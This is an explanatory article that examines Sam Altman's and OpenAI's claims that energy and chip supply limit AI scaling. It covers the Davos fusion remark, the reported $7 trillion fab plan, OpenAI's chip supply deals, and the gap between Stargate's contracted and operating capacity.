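# Sam Altman and OpenAI on chips and energy as limits to AI scaling

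## The January 2024 claim that AI needs an energy breakthrough

Since January 2024, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have argued that progress in artificial intelligence depends on building far more chip factories, data centres and power plants than others plan to build. Altman made an early and much-quoted version of this argument that month at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, where he said that future AI would need an energy breakthrough.

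### Chips, power and capacity

AI scaling means using more compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, to improve AI and serve more users. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), his written evidence to the US Senate, Altman said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step of improvement therefore requires multiplying resources by the same factor. If the first step takes ten times the original resources, the second takes a hundred times and the third a thousand times. Altman added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months and that lower prices lead to much more use, so on his account cheaper AI increases the need for hardware.

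AI hardware depends on a long supply chain, and a shortage at any link holds up the rest. Chip factories, called fabs, make processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI needs. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one AI accelerator, often called a GPU. Server makers mount accelerators in racks, data centres house and cool the racks, and power plants supply the electricity.

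*OpenAI's Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot* (Sloan, 2024) cites a Dell executive who said that one accelerator of early 2024 drew about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. Raul Martynek, head of the data centre operator DataBank, told Sloan that a rack used to need 10 to 20 kilowatts and now needed 40 to 100. Whole installations use more power per chip than the chip itself draws. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, told senators in May 2025 that his company managed more than 250,000 GPUs on 360 megawatts (MW) (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, and at the same ratio a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, would run roughly 700,000 accelerators.

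Figures in gigawatts can measure different things. A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can deliver at one moment, and its capacity factor is its average output divided by that maximum. A 100 MW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% averages 25 MW over the year, but an AI data centre needs power day and night. A data centre's IT capacity counts only the power available to its computers. A site with 100 MW of IT capacity might need 120 or 130 MW from its supplier, because cooling and other overhead also use power.

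### What Altman said in Davos

Altman made the remark on Tuesday 16 January 2024, at a Bloomberg event on the sidelines of the forum. "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," he said, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). He added, "It motivates us to go invest more in fusion." Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as stars do. No company was selling electricity from fusion at the time, and none is now.

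In the longer version that Sloan quoted, Altman said the world needed fusion or "radically cheaper solar [power] plus storage, or something at massive scale". He also told the audience that he wished the world would embrace nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers today's nuclear plants. Solar panels, batteries and fission reactors already existed, but on this view they were too expensive or too few were being built.

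Two days later, Altman sat on a panel in the forum's own programme. The two appearances are easy to confuse, but Popular Science's *Sam Altman* places the energy remark at the Bloomberg event and the panel on the Thursday. The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024), a selection of his key quotes from the panel, covers productivity, trust and payment for content, but not energy.

Altman had already linked AI to energy in May 2023, at a conference held by the payments company Stripe. *Sam Altman is plowing ahead with nuclear fusion* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he said the most capable system possible would need "high amounts of energy". He called intelligence and energy the two most important inputs in the economy and expected the cost of both to fall dramatically. At Davos he went further, saying that AI needs an energy breakthrough.

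The claim was also vague. Altman did not say how much energy AI would need, when it would need it, or what he meant by "there." His remark has three possible readings, which need to be tested separately. He could have meant that AI will hit a physical ceiling, or that without new energy it will cost more and arrive later. The remark also works as a case for investing in energy companies, and Altman had a large stake in one.

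### Is there a physical ceiling?

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, or what a high-efficiency lightbulb uses in a couple of minutes. He did not explain how he got the figure, define an average query or say whether the figure includes cooling.

Suppose ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion queries a day, a volume commonly attributed to it in mid-2025. Then:

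- 2.5 billion queries × 0.34 watt-hours = 850 million watt-hours, or 850 megawatt-hours, a day
- 850 megawatt-hours ÷ 24 hours ≈ 35 MW of average demand

The estimate for ChatGPT's queries is about a tenth of what CoreWeave alone was using, and doubling either input raises it to only about 70 MW. Data centres consumed roughly 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and one projection has that share tripling by 2028 (Gillin, 2026, *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power*). The 2023 share is an average of around 20 GW, several hundred times the estimate for ChatGPT's queries.

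So answering ordinary questions does not explain demand in gigawatts. The per-query figure seems to leave out training, among other things. Ami Badani, marketing chief of the chip designer Arm, said in 2024 that training OpenAI's video generator Sora took 100,000 chips at full power. At CoreWeave's ratio that is about 144 MW for one model, though Arm has a commercial interest in promoting efficient chips. Research experiments and generating video with the finished model also need compute.

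The energy used per query can also grow. Altman testified about a newer way to improve models by spending more compute on each answer. If the average query needed thirty times the energy, the same 2.5 billion queries a day would draw about 1.1 GW. Agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, raise the average energy per query. Operators also have to build for the busiest hour and leave room for next year's users, so they order more capacity than they use on average.

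Altman's logarithmic scaling claim is the best argument for an eventual ceiling. If a 100 MW cluster grew tenfold three times with no gain in efficiency, it would draw 100 GW, more than a fifth of average US electricity consumption. This overstates the growth, because chips and software do get more efficient. Even without those gains, supplying the power would be an enormous construction programme, but nothing in physics stops a country from building 100 GW of gas, solar or fission plants. Altman's Davos remark is therefore wrong if he meant a physical limit.

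He has since defended AI's energy consumption on other grounds. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He argued that a fair comparison must count the roughly twenty years of life and food a person needs before they can answer a question, and that AI has probably caught up in efficiency on that basis. Tom's Hardware objected that if the comparison counts a human's past, it should also count human history towards AI's total, because people invented AI. Other commentators found it dehumanising to treat a childhood as an energy input.

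The arithmetic favors neither side as strongly as each suggests. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or about 17,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years, which is as much as one 1,000-watt accelerator uses in two years. Training a large model takes many thousands of accelerators, but the finished model can then serve hundreds of millions of people. The comparison is about efficiency per answer, which doesn't determine how many power plants AI needs, because a more efficient technology can still use more energy in total.

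### Cost and speed

Altman developed the cost argument at the Senate hearing of 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Budd asked how federal policy could help AI development, and Altman answered that robots would eventually make chips and network gear cheaply, "but an electron is an electron". Eventually, he said, "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy". This seems to be the first prominent use of the line, though he may have said it earlier. In the Stripe remarks of 2023, he described both costs as falling but did not say that one would converge on the other. A month after the hearing, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he added a condition, writing that the convergence should come as data centre production "gets automated".

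The condition matters because electricity is currently a small part of the cost of AI computing. US industrial users paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in January 2024, so an accelerator that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of overhead, costs about $1,000 a year to power. Accelerators of that generation sold for tens of thousands of dollars each. Cutting the electricity price to one cent per kilowatt-hour would save under $900 a year per accelerator, which would not change the economics much. The electricity for a thousand ChatGPT queries costs less than 3 cents, based on Altman's figure for energy use per query.

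Energy can only dominate the cost of AI once hardware has become very cheap. That may happen, and if it does, Altman's reasoning is sound, because AI cannot cost less than the inputs that cannot get cheaper. But his claim is a forecast about robots and chip factories at least as much as about power, and it gives little support to the idea that AI in the 2020s depends on a new energy source.

In *AI Doesn't Need More Energy*, Sasha Luccioni (2025), a researcher on AI's environmental impact, rejected the premise and tied Altman's line to a Silicon Valley vision of pursuing human-level AI through ever bigger systems. If developers chose smaller models for many tasks, energy demand would depend on that choice rather than being a fixed requirement of progress. Her objection is strongest for serving users, where a small model is often enough. It is weaker against the claim that the most capable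 models need more compute, which is what Altman's logarithm is about.

How quickly power can be added is a better reason for worry. Intrator told the senators that finding power was a problem, and that finding enough for a very large site was harder. He said companies were using up the spare capacity in the existing system and would then have to bring new supply online. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that state and local permits typically took six to nine months and a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. A fusion plant would face these delays too, since it also needs land, permits and usually a grid connection, which some critics regard as the true shortage.

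### The investor's case

Altman said at Davos that the need for energy "motivates us to go invest more in fusion". He had already invested $375 million in Helion Energy, a fusion company in Washington State, in 2021. Axios (2024) described this as his largest personal investment. He also had an undisclosed stake in Oklo, a company developing small fission reactors. By April 2024 he had joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others in putting $20 million into Exowatt, whose container-sized units use sunlight to heat a block of material that stores the energy for later.

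Altman had invested in a company working on each technology he recommended (fusion, fission, and solar with storage). This does not make the recommendation insincere. He has backed Helion since 2015, long before ChatGPT, and someone who believes energy will limit progress would naturally invest in it. But he stood to gain if governments and other investors agreed with him, so his word alone is weak evidence that these particular technologies are necessary. Martynek, whose business is finding power for data centres, called $20 million "a pittance" for the problem and expected no real impact from such ventures within three to five years.

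Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, saying that Helion and OpenAI were starting to explore working together "at significant scale", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He kept his financial interest in Helion and said he would recuse himself from any negotiations. He had made a similar move at Oklo in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*.

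The evidence for the size of the possible deal is weaker, because it comes from an Axios report that cited one unnamed person. Under the framework in that report, OpenAI would get 12.5% of Helion's output, or 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. Helion's total output would then be 40 GW by 2030 and 400 GW by 2035. Its planned reactors produce 50 MW each, so it would have to install 800 of them by 2030 and another 7,200 by 2035, according to a TechCrunch calculation that appears in BusinessGhana's *Helion in talks with OpenAi*.

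Helion has yet to complete the first, and it has a poor record of meeting its target dates. In late 2021 the company said it would demonstrate net electricity by 2024, meaning its machine would produce more electricity than it consumed. In 2022 Altman said that Helion would also answer every question needed to design a mass-producible generator by 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that 2024 had passed with no news of a breakthrough.

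In May 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy fusion electricity from Helion by 2028. The plant for that contract, Orion, is under construction at Malaga in Washington State and received two licences from the state's health department in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026). A Helion funding round reached $500 million in September, according to Stiffler's *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (2026). In October, Stiffler's *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* (2026) reported a possible federal award for chips that can handle the huge electrical pulses in Helion's machines.

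Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that Helion had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. The site now promises undefined "initial operations" that year. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the plant would certainly not reach its full 50 MW in 2028, and Neuhauser wrote that full power would come no earlier than 2029 or 2030. Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity, and both companies declined to comment.

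Helion also lowered the goal for Polaris, the prototype preceding Orion, from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". A machine could meet the new goal while consuming far more electricity than it produces. Helion says it changed the goal because the industry had never defined net electricity well, but the term has a plain meaning and other developers use it.

Some physicists doubt that the design can work. Timothée Nicolas concluded in a 2026 paper that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, though he places himself "on the pessimistic side of the spectrum". Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's ions can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that it can recover electricity far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the ions cool. Net electricity from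 Polaris would do much to settle the dispute, but Helion has withdrawn that target.

Even complete success at Orion would be small next to AI's demand. Fifty megawatts would power about 35,000 accelerators at CoreWeave's ratio.

### Whether AI has needed the breakthrough

Altman soon put less weight on an energy breakthrough. According to third-party notes on a November 2024 interview, titled *Abundant intelligence and abundant energy will lead to solving every problem*, he thought solar with storage was improving enough to suffice even without a big advance in nuclear energy. Six months later, Senator John Curtis asked him how to protect households from rising electricity bills. Altman called for much more generation. He expected the short-term answer to be "more natural gas", with some help from solar, and hoped for advanced fission and fusion in the medium term, according to *Senator emphasizes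 Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*, from the Office of Senator John Curtis.

Altman continued to treat energy as a limit. The episode summary for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a later interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, lists energy as "the binding constraint to chip-building". Events have supported the claim that AI needs more energy, but not the claim that it needs a new kind. OpenAI's new sites rely largely on natural gas, and no fusion plant supplies any data centre. By June 2025 Altman was writing that "the takeoff has started", although none of the breakthroughs he had asked for at Davos had arrived.

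As of December 2026, AI has not needed an energy breakthrough. The claim could still come true at some much larger scale, or for a company that wants to grow as fast without burning gas. Altman set no date, so events so far do not conclusively prove him wrong.

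## The reported plan to raise trillions of dollars for chip factories

On 8 February 2024, three weeks after Davos, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars, perhaps as much as $7 trillion, to expand the world's chip production. Altman had not given that number in public, and within about a week The Information disputed that he was raising that much.

### The report and the correction

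The Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that Altman was in talks with investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates (opening paragraphs reproduced in OODA Loop, 2024). The project would expand chip-building capacity and the power supply for AI, at a cost of several trillion dollars. Only one of these people gave the range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The Journal added that the fundraising faced "significant obstacles".

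OpenAI, investors, chip makers and power providers would together pay for the fabs, according to HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others*. Existing chip makers would build and run them, potentially dozens within a few years, according to Maginative's *Sam Altman Is Raising Trillions to Boost the World’s Chip-Building Capacity*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* noted that the fabs would also serve customers other than OpenAI. Seven trillion dollars is about 13 times global chip sales in 2023, which the Journal put at $527 billion, as quoted in thevergetoday's *The latest rumor about Sam Altman’s AI chip-building dream*.

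Stephanie Palazzolo corrected the report in The Information's *No, Sam Altman Isn’t Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips* (2024). Altman had privately told people that $7 trillion was the total that all participants would need to invest over a period of years, including land and power for data centres as well as chip manufacturing. On this account, he was not asking anyone for a fund of that size.

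Altman made a much more modest statement in a post on X the day before the Journal's story. He wrote that the world needed more fab capacity, energy and data centres "than people are currently planning to build", and that OpenAI would try to help. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked about the $7 trillion in March 2024, Altman denied ever saying that OpenAI was raising it.

Much of the story remains unconfirmed. The $7 trillion figure and the explanation of it both come from private conversations, and no prospectus or term sheet is public. It is also unknown how much the Emirati government considered investing, or whether any chip maker agreed to run the fabs.

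### What $7 trillion would buy

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, said in April 2024 that its first three fabs in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion. Using that price:

- $65 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $22 billion per fab
- $7 trillion ÷ $22 billion ≈ 320 fabs
- $5 trillion ÷ $22 billion ≈ 230 fabs

Either result is far more than "dozens". Cade Metz and Tripp Mickle of the New York Times reported in September 2024, again citing unnamed people, that Altman had spoken to TSMC of 36 fabs plus data centres. Thirty-six fabs would cost about $790 billion, or 11% of $7 trillion. Even at twice the price per fab, more than three quarters of the money would be left. $7 trillion therefore makes little sense as a budget for fabs alone, which supports The Information's account.

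Spending on data centres could easily account for the rest. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 1.1 GW site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capital cost of $35 billion. At that price, the remaining $6.2 trillion would pay for almost 200 GW of data centres, excluding the cost of new power plants.

The fabs could make enough chips to fill those data centres quickly. TSMC planned for its first two Arizona fabs to process more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 300,000 each. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a fab cuts its chips, and one wafer might yield 50 working processors the size of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of early 2024. A fab that made only these processors would produce 15 million a year, which would need 21 GW at the 1.4 kilowatts per GPU that CoreWeave reported. That figure is too high because data centres also need other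 processors and networking chips. But even at a quarter of that rate, 36 fabs would fill about 190 GW of data centres every year.

A country or investor that paid for dozens of fabs would soon need to spend several times as much on data centers with enough power to run the chips.

$7 trillion no longer looks outlandish as an estimate for a whole industry. In a later analysis of who uses AI compute, Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, which would add up to $7 trillion in about seven years. But most of that money goes to data centres and the equipment inside them, and many companies are spending it separately. There is no single partnership like the one the Journal reported.

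### Showmanship, resources and risk

Sam Lessin, a venture investor and former Facebook executive, objected to the fundraising itself. In a post titled "The Era of Absurdist Capitalism", he wrote that when someone seeks trillions, "you have to question what has happened to society/our system", according to Fortune (2024). He called the effort "showmanship" meant to attract a loyal following. Part of this objection is weaker after The Information's correction, since Altman was apparently not asking for the whole sum. Lessin still had a point about incentives, because a request for hundreds of billions looks restrained next to one for trillions. Altman also did little to dispel the story, and joked on X that he might as well ask for eight trillion.

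Fortune reported the same month that Sasha Luccioni, who would later reject Altman's claims about energy, had warned about the natural resources that AI systems and chips on this scale would require. Running 200 GW of data centres around the clock would take more than two fifths as much electricity as the United States uses, which supports her warning. Altman's answer has been to build more power plants. That addresses a shortage of electricity, but not the gas, land and water that the plants and data centres consume.

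Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thought the $7 trillion figure ignored progress in chips. Speaking in Dubai that week, he said that anyone who assumed computers would never get faster might conclude that AI needed "14 different planets" and several more suns. He expected the world to build about $1 trillion of new data centres over four to five years, and joked that $7 trillion would buy "all the GPUs, apparently". Huang had reason to play down the need for new factories, because they might have made the chips he sells plentiful.

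Huang was right that chips would improve. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of TPUs (the AI chips Broadcom makes with Google) that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Despite these efficiency gains, the industry is spending close to $1 trillion a year, four to five times the rate Huang predicted.

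TSMC's executives were the most dismissive. Metz and Mickle reported that they took to calling Altman a "podcasting bro". C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said publicly in June 2024 that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe". TSMC had good reason to be cautious. A fab takes two to three years to build and must then run nearly full to pay for itself, so the chip maker is left with the losses if the expected demand doesn't arrive. The customer that predicted the demand loses much less, unless it has promised to buy the output.

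TSMC has since gone part of the way toward the expansion Altman wanted. It spent about $30 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2024, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. At $22 billion a fab, even the 2026 budget would pay for only two or three.

### Buying chips instead of building fabs

By September 2024, according to Metz and Mickle, Altman had scaled his ambitions down to hundreds of billions of dollars. In three weeks of autumn 2025, OpenAI announced agreements to buy so many chips that its suppliers would have reason to expand, but none of the agreements committed OpenAI to building a chip factory.

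The first arrangement was with Nvidia. Under a letter of intent dated 22 September 2025, OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt came into use. Critics called this circular, since OpenAI could use Nvidia's money to buy Nvidia's chips. It would also have made Nvidia a major owner of its own customer.

The $100 billion investment never happened in that form. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced on 27 February that Nvidia was investing $30 billion, as part of a $110 billion funding round with SoftBank and Amazon. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), this stake replaced the letter of intent, and Nvidia was expected to ship its Vera Rubin systems to OpenAI in the autumn. Nvidia has nonetheless taken on more risk for OpenAI by agreeing to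 back the first phase of a campus in Ohio with up to $105 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed on 6 October 2025 to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of accelerators over several years. It also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in steps as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, so AMD is in effect paying OpenAI in stock to place a large order. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. It is unclear how much of it AMD has delivered.

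In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent on 1 October 2025 to supply memory for OpenAI's data centres. The target was 900,000 wafers a month of DRAM, roughly 40% of world output by estimates at the time. DRAM is the type of memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. Letters of intent are not orders, and it is unclear how much memory OpenAI has bought since.

OpenAI came closest to making its own chips through its agreement with Broadcom. On 13 October 2025, the two companies said they would deploy 10 GW of OpenAI-designed accelerators by the end of 2029. On 24 June 2026, they unveiled the first, Jalapeño, an inference chip, which runs finished models rather than training new ones. OpenAI said that the chip went from design to production in nine months, with help from the company's own models, and that its own early tests showed substantially better performance per watt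 than the best existing chips. OpenAI still depends on outside fabs to make Jalapeño.

The schedule has become less clear since then. ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) reported that deployment with partners such as Microsoft would start by the end of 2026. Sina Finance's *OpenAI in talks to deploy its "Jalapeño" AI chips* (2026) cited one unnamed person who said in December that Jalapeño would not ship in volume until the end of 2027. Both reports can be true if the first installations are small.

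That December story began with The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center* (2026). OpenAI is discussing putting about 300 MW of the chips, or 3% of the 10 GW in the Broadcom agreement, in a data centre that it would lease from SB Energy. SoftBank is SB Energy's majority owner and a major investor in OpenAI. One person cited by Sina Finance said lenders and SB Energy had discussed an interest rate in the high teens, but another said the rate was not final. At 18%, interest on each $1 billion borrowed would be $180 million a year. A rate that high would compensate lenders for the risk that worried TSMC in 2024, that demand would fall short and leave someone else to cover the cost.

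### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

The Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom agreements add up to 26 GW. On 6 November 2025, a day after OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of federal loan guarantees, Altman wrote on X that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Unlike the $7 trillion figure, this total came from Altman himself and covered only OpenAI's plans. He expected the company's annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025 and reach hundreds of billions by 2030.

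Three months later, in February, OpenAI was telling investors that it would spend much less, about $600 billion by 2030, according to an unnamed person cited by Fortune (2026). Hess (2026) reported that the plan had grown to $750 billion by July. A company presentation from the same month, obtained by the Financial Times, put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026).

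| Date | Total | Period | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Altman's post on X |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | To 2030 | Unnamed person, in Fortune |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | To 2030 | Press report, in Hess |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Company presentation, in Stan |

These totals cover different periods and perhaps different things. Stan cautions that the February figure was for compute alone, while the July presentation also counted infrastructure. The difference in periods matters even more. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion over five years, which is close to the presentation's $856 billion. OpenAI seems to have cut its plans in February and then restored most of the cut, although spending will not be even in practice and the original plan may have put more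 of it in the later years.

It is unclear whether OpenAI can afford this. The presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from roughly $36 billion in 2026, and a cumulative cash shortfall of $278 billion over the five years. OpenAI's partners would finance much of the rest. Spending then accelerated in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

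### Are chips the limit in late 2026?

The case for more fabs depends on chips being scarcer than everything else AI needs, and they were scarce as 2026 began. Wei said in October 2025 that TSMC's capacity for AI was very tight in both chipmaking and advanced packaging. In January 2026 he said he had asked customers whether they had enough power for their data centres, and they had told him that they had planned for power years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Customers have an interest in telling a supplier to build more, but TSMC raised its spending in response.

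Memory supply was at least as tight. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved all its memory production for 2026. Two months later, Micron said it had sold its entire 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory and expected shortages to last beyond that year. Both companies profit when shortages raise prices, but their signed contracts are stronger evidence of a shortage than their forecasts.

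Chip production has still grown quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October 2026 estimate by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was introducing the H100. Epoch AI says that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. Sales figures alone can't distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of money or sites, but they show that existing manufacturers have more than doubled output every year without the partnership that Altman reportedly proposed.

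Rental prices are a more direct but noisy measure of scarcity. Delivery times for GPUs had reached 15 months by June 2026, according to Zhitong Finance's *GPU rents under short-term pressure, delivery times stretch to 15 months* (2026). Yet the hourly rent for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, fell from $6.11 to $4.22 in three weeks. Rents for installed chips can fall while waits for new ones remain long, because the rental market reacts within days and a fab takes years to build.

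The market turned more sharply in November, when rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to Cailian Press's *Nvidia chip rental prices reportedly plunge by up to 40%* (2026), which drew on The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (2026). Some AI startups were also trying to rent out servers they no longer needed, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* (2026).

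Cailian Press gave three causes. New US export controls had left chips meant for export in the American market, borrowing had become more expensive, and delays in building data centres had reduced the number of chips that companies could install. The first cause is a local surplus, which doesn't show that the world has enough fabs. The other two suggest that money and sites had become scarcer than chips for at least some American buyers.

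It is too early to call this a glut. SpaceX, which rents out AI computing, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used to train models were still rising. Musk is selling those clusters, so his claim warrants some caution. Even so, SpaceX's reduced price is more than twice the June spot price of a B200, though the two markets are not identical.

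## What the Stargate project promised and what has been built

Accelerators need a data centre with enough power to run them. OpenAI's main effort to get such data centres is Stargate, which President Donald Trump announced on 21 January 2025, alongside Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle. OpenAI has since signed contracts for more than 10 GW of capacity. Its first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, operates at about 0.8 GW.

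### The announcement and the money

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The initial equity would come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an AI fund owned by Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for Stargate's finances and OpenAI for its operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman.

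Elon Musk wrote on X the next day that the investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site. Musk gave no evidence for his claim. He also owned a rival AI company and was in a legal feud with OpenAI. *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025), an AFP story published by Fortune, cited Wall Street Journal figures of roughly $30 billion in cash at SoftBank and $11 billion in cash and securities at Oracle.

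The Information reported that Altman had told colleagues SoftBank and OpenAI would each commit $19 billion and own 40% of Stargate. Accounts of that report differ on the other two investors, Oracle and MGX. AFP wrote that they would put in about $7 billion each, while Data Center Dynamics gave $7 billion as their combined share. The equity therefore came to about $52 billion or $45 billion, and the partners would have to raise the rest of the first $100 billion, mostly by borrowing. OpenAI had raised only about $20 billion in its history, so it needed new money even for its own share.

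Musk was right that the partners did not have $500 billion, or even $100 billion, in hand. That is normal for infrastructure, where developers usually borrow against each site once it has a customer. But the word "immediately" in the announcement was misleading.

In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the venture had signed no data centre deals in six months, according to Fortune (2025). SoftBank and OpenAI had disagreed over terms, including where to build. Their new goal was one small data centre by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. The two companies responded that they were moving "with urgency on site assessments", according to a Reuters story in The Standard.

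A day after the Journal's report, OpenAI announced an agreement with Oracle for 4.5 GW. The report and the announcement can both be true, because the name Stargate by then covered more than the joint venture. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) defined it as the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included separate deals with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) later called it a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data centre plans.

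### Where the 10 GW target came from

The written announcement of January 2025 contains no figure in gigawatts, though one of the partners may have mentioned 10 GW at the time. By July, OpenAI was describing its White House announcement as a commitment to invest $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts" of infrastructure over four years. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) omits the $500 billion and mentions only a commitment to "securing" 10 GW by 2029.

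The newer wording is easier to satisfy, because a company can secure 10 GW by signing contracts but has to spend the money to invest $500 billion. The two targets may also differ in size. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion for 824 MW of IT capacity, or about 1.2 GW including cooling and other overhead. At that price, 10 GW would cost about $380 billion if all of it were IT capacity and about $260 billion if it included overhead. OpenAI has not said whether its figure includes overhead, and its partners include it for some sites but not others.

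### From plans to operating capacity

Planned capacity is what a company intends to build, with or without signed agreements. Contracted capacity is what it has secured by agreement, even if construction has not started. Operating capacity has power and installed chips, and is running workloads. Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI switched from reporting planned capacity to reporting contracted capacity, and none of its totals measured operating capacity. The last column below uses Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which draws on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements.

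| Date | OpenAI's figure | Kind of capacity | Operating at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 5 GW | "Under development" | Less than 103 MW |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW | Planned | 103 MW |
| January 2026 | "Well beyond halfway" to 10 GW | Planned | 206 MW |
| April 2026 | Over 10 GW | Contracted | 206 MW |
| August 2026 | About 8 GW more, in Ohio | Contracted | 412 MW |

When OpenAI (2025) named five new sites in September 2025, it forecast that it would secure the full 10 GW by the end of that year. In January, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* described progress as only "well beyond halfway". The company had passed 10 GW by 29 April 2026, about four months later than forecast but well before 2029. OpenAI said it had added more than 3 GW in the preceding 90 days, so the total at the end of January was probably around 7 GW, little more than in September.

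The contracts show that developers, lenders and cloud companies were willing to commit to OpenAI. But on the day OpenAI announced it had passed 10 GW, Abilene was operating at about 2% of that.

Abilene has grown quickly since. Each of its eight buildings has about 103 MW of IT capacity. Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's chief executive, said on 10 September 2026 that Oracle had delivered six of them, or 618 MW. Based on how long an earlier building took to finish, Epoch AI estimates that the last two were operating by 1 November, which would bring the campus to 824 MW. Oracle gave no date for those two, so the 618 MW figure is more certain.

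Satellite images show roofs and cooling equipment but not whether the chips inside are running. In mid-April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating, the capacity of only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its date for the other two to late May.

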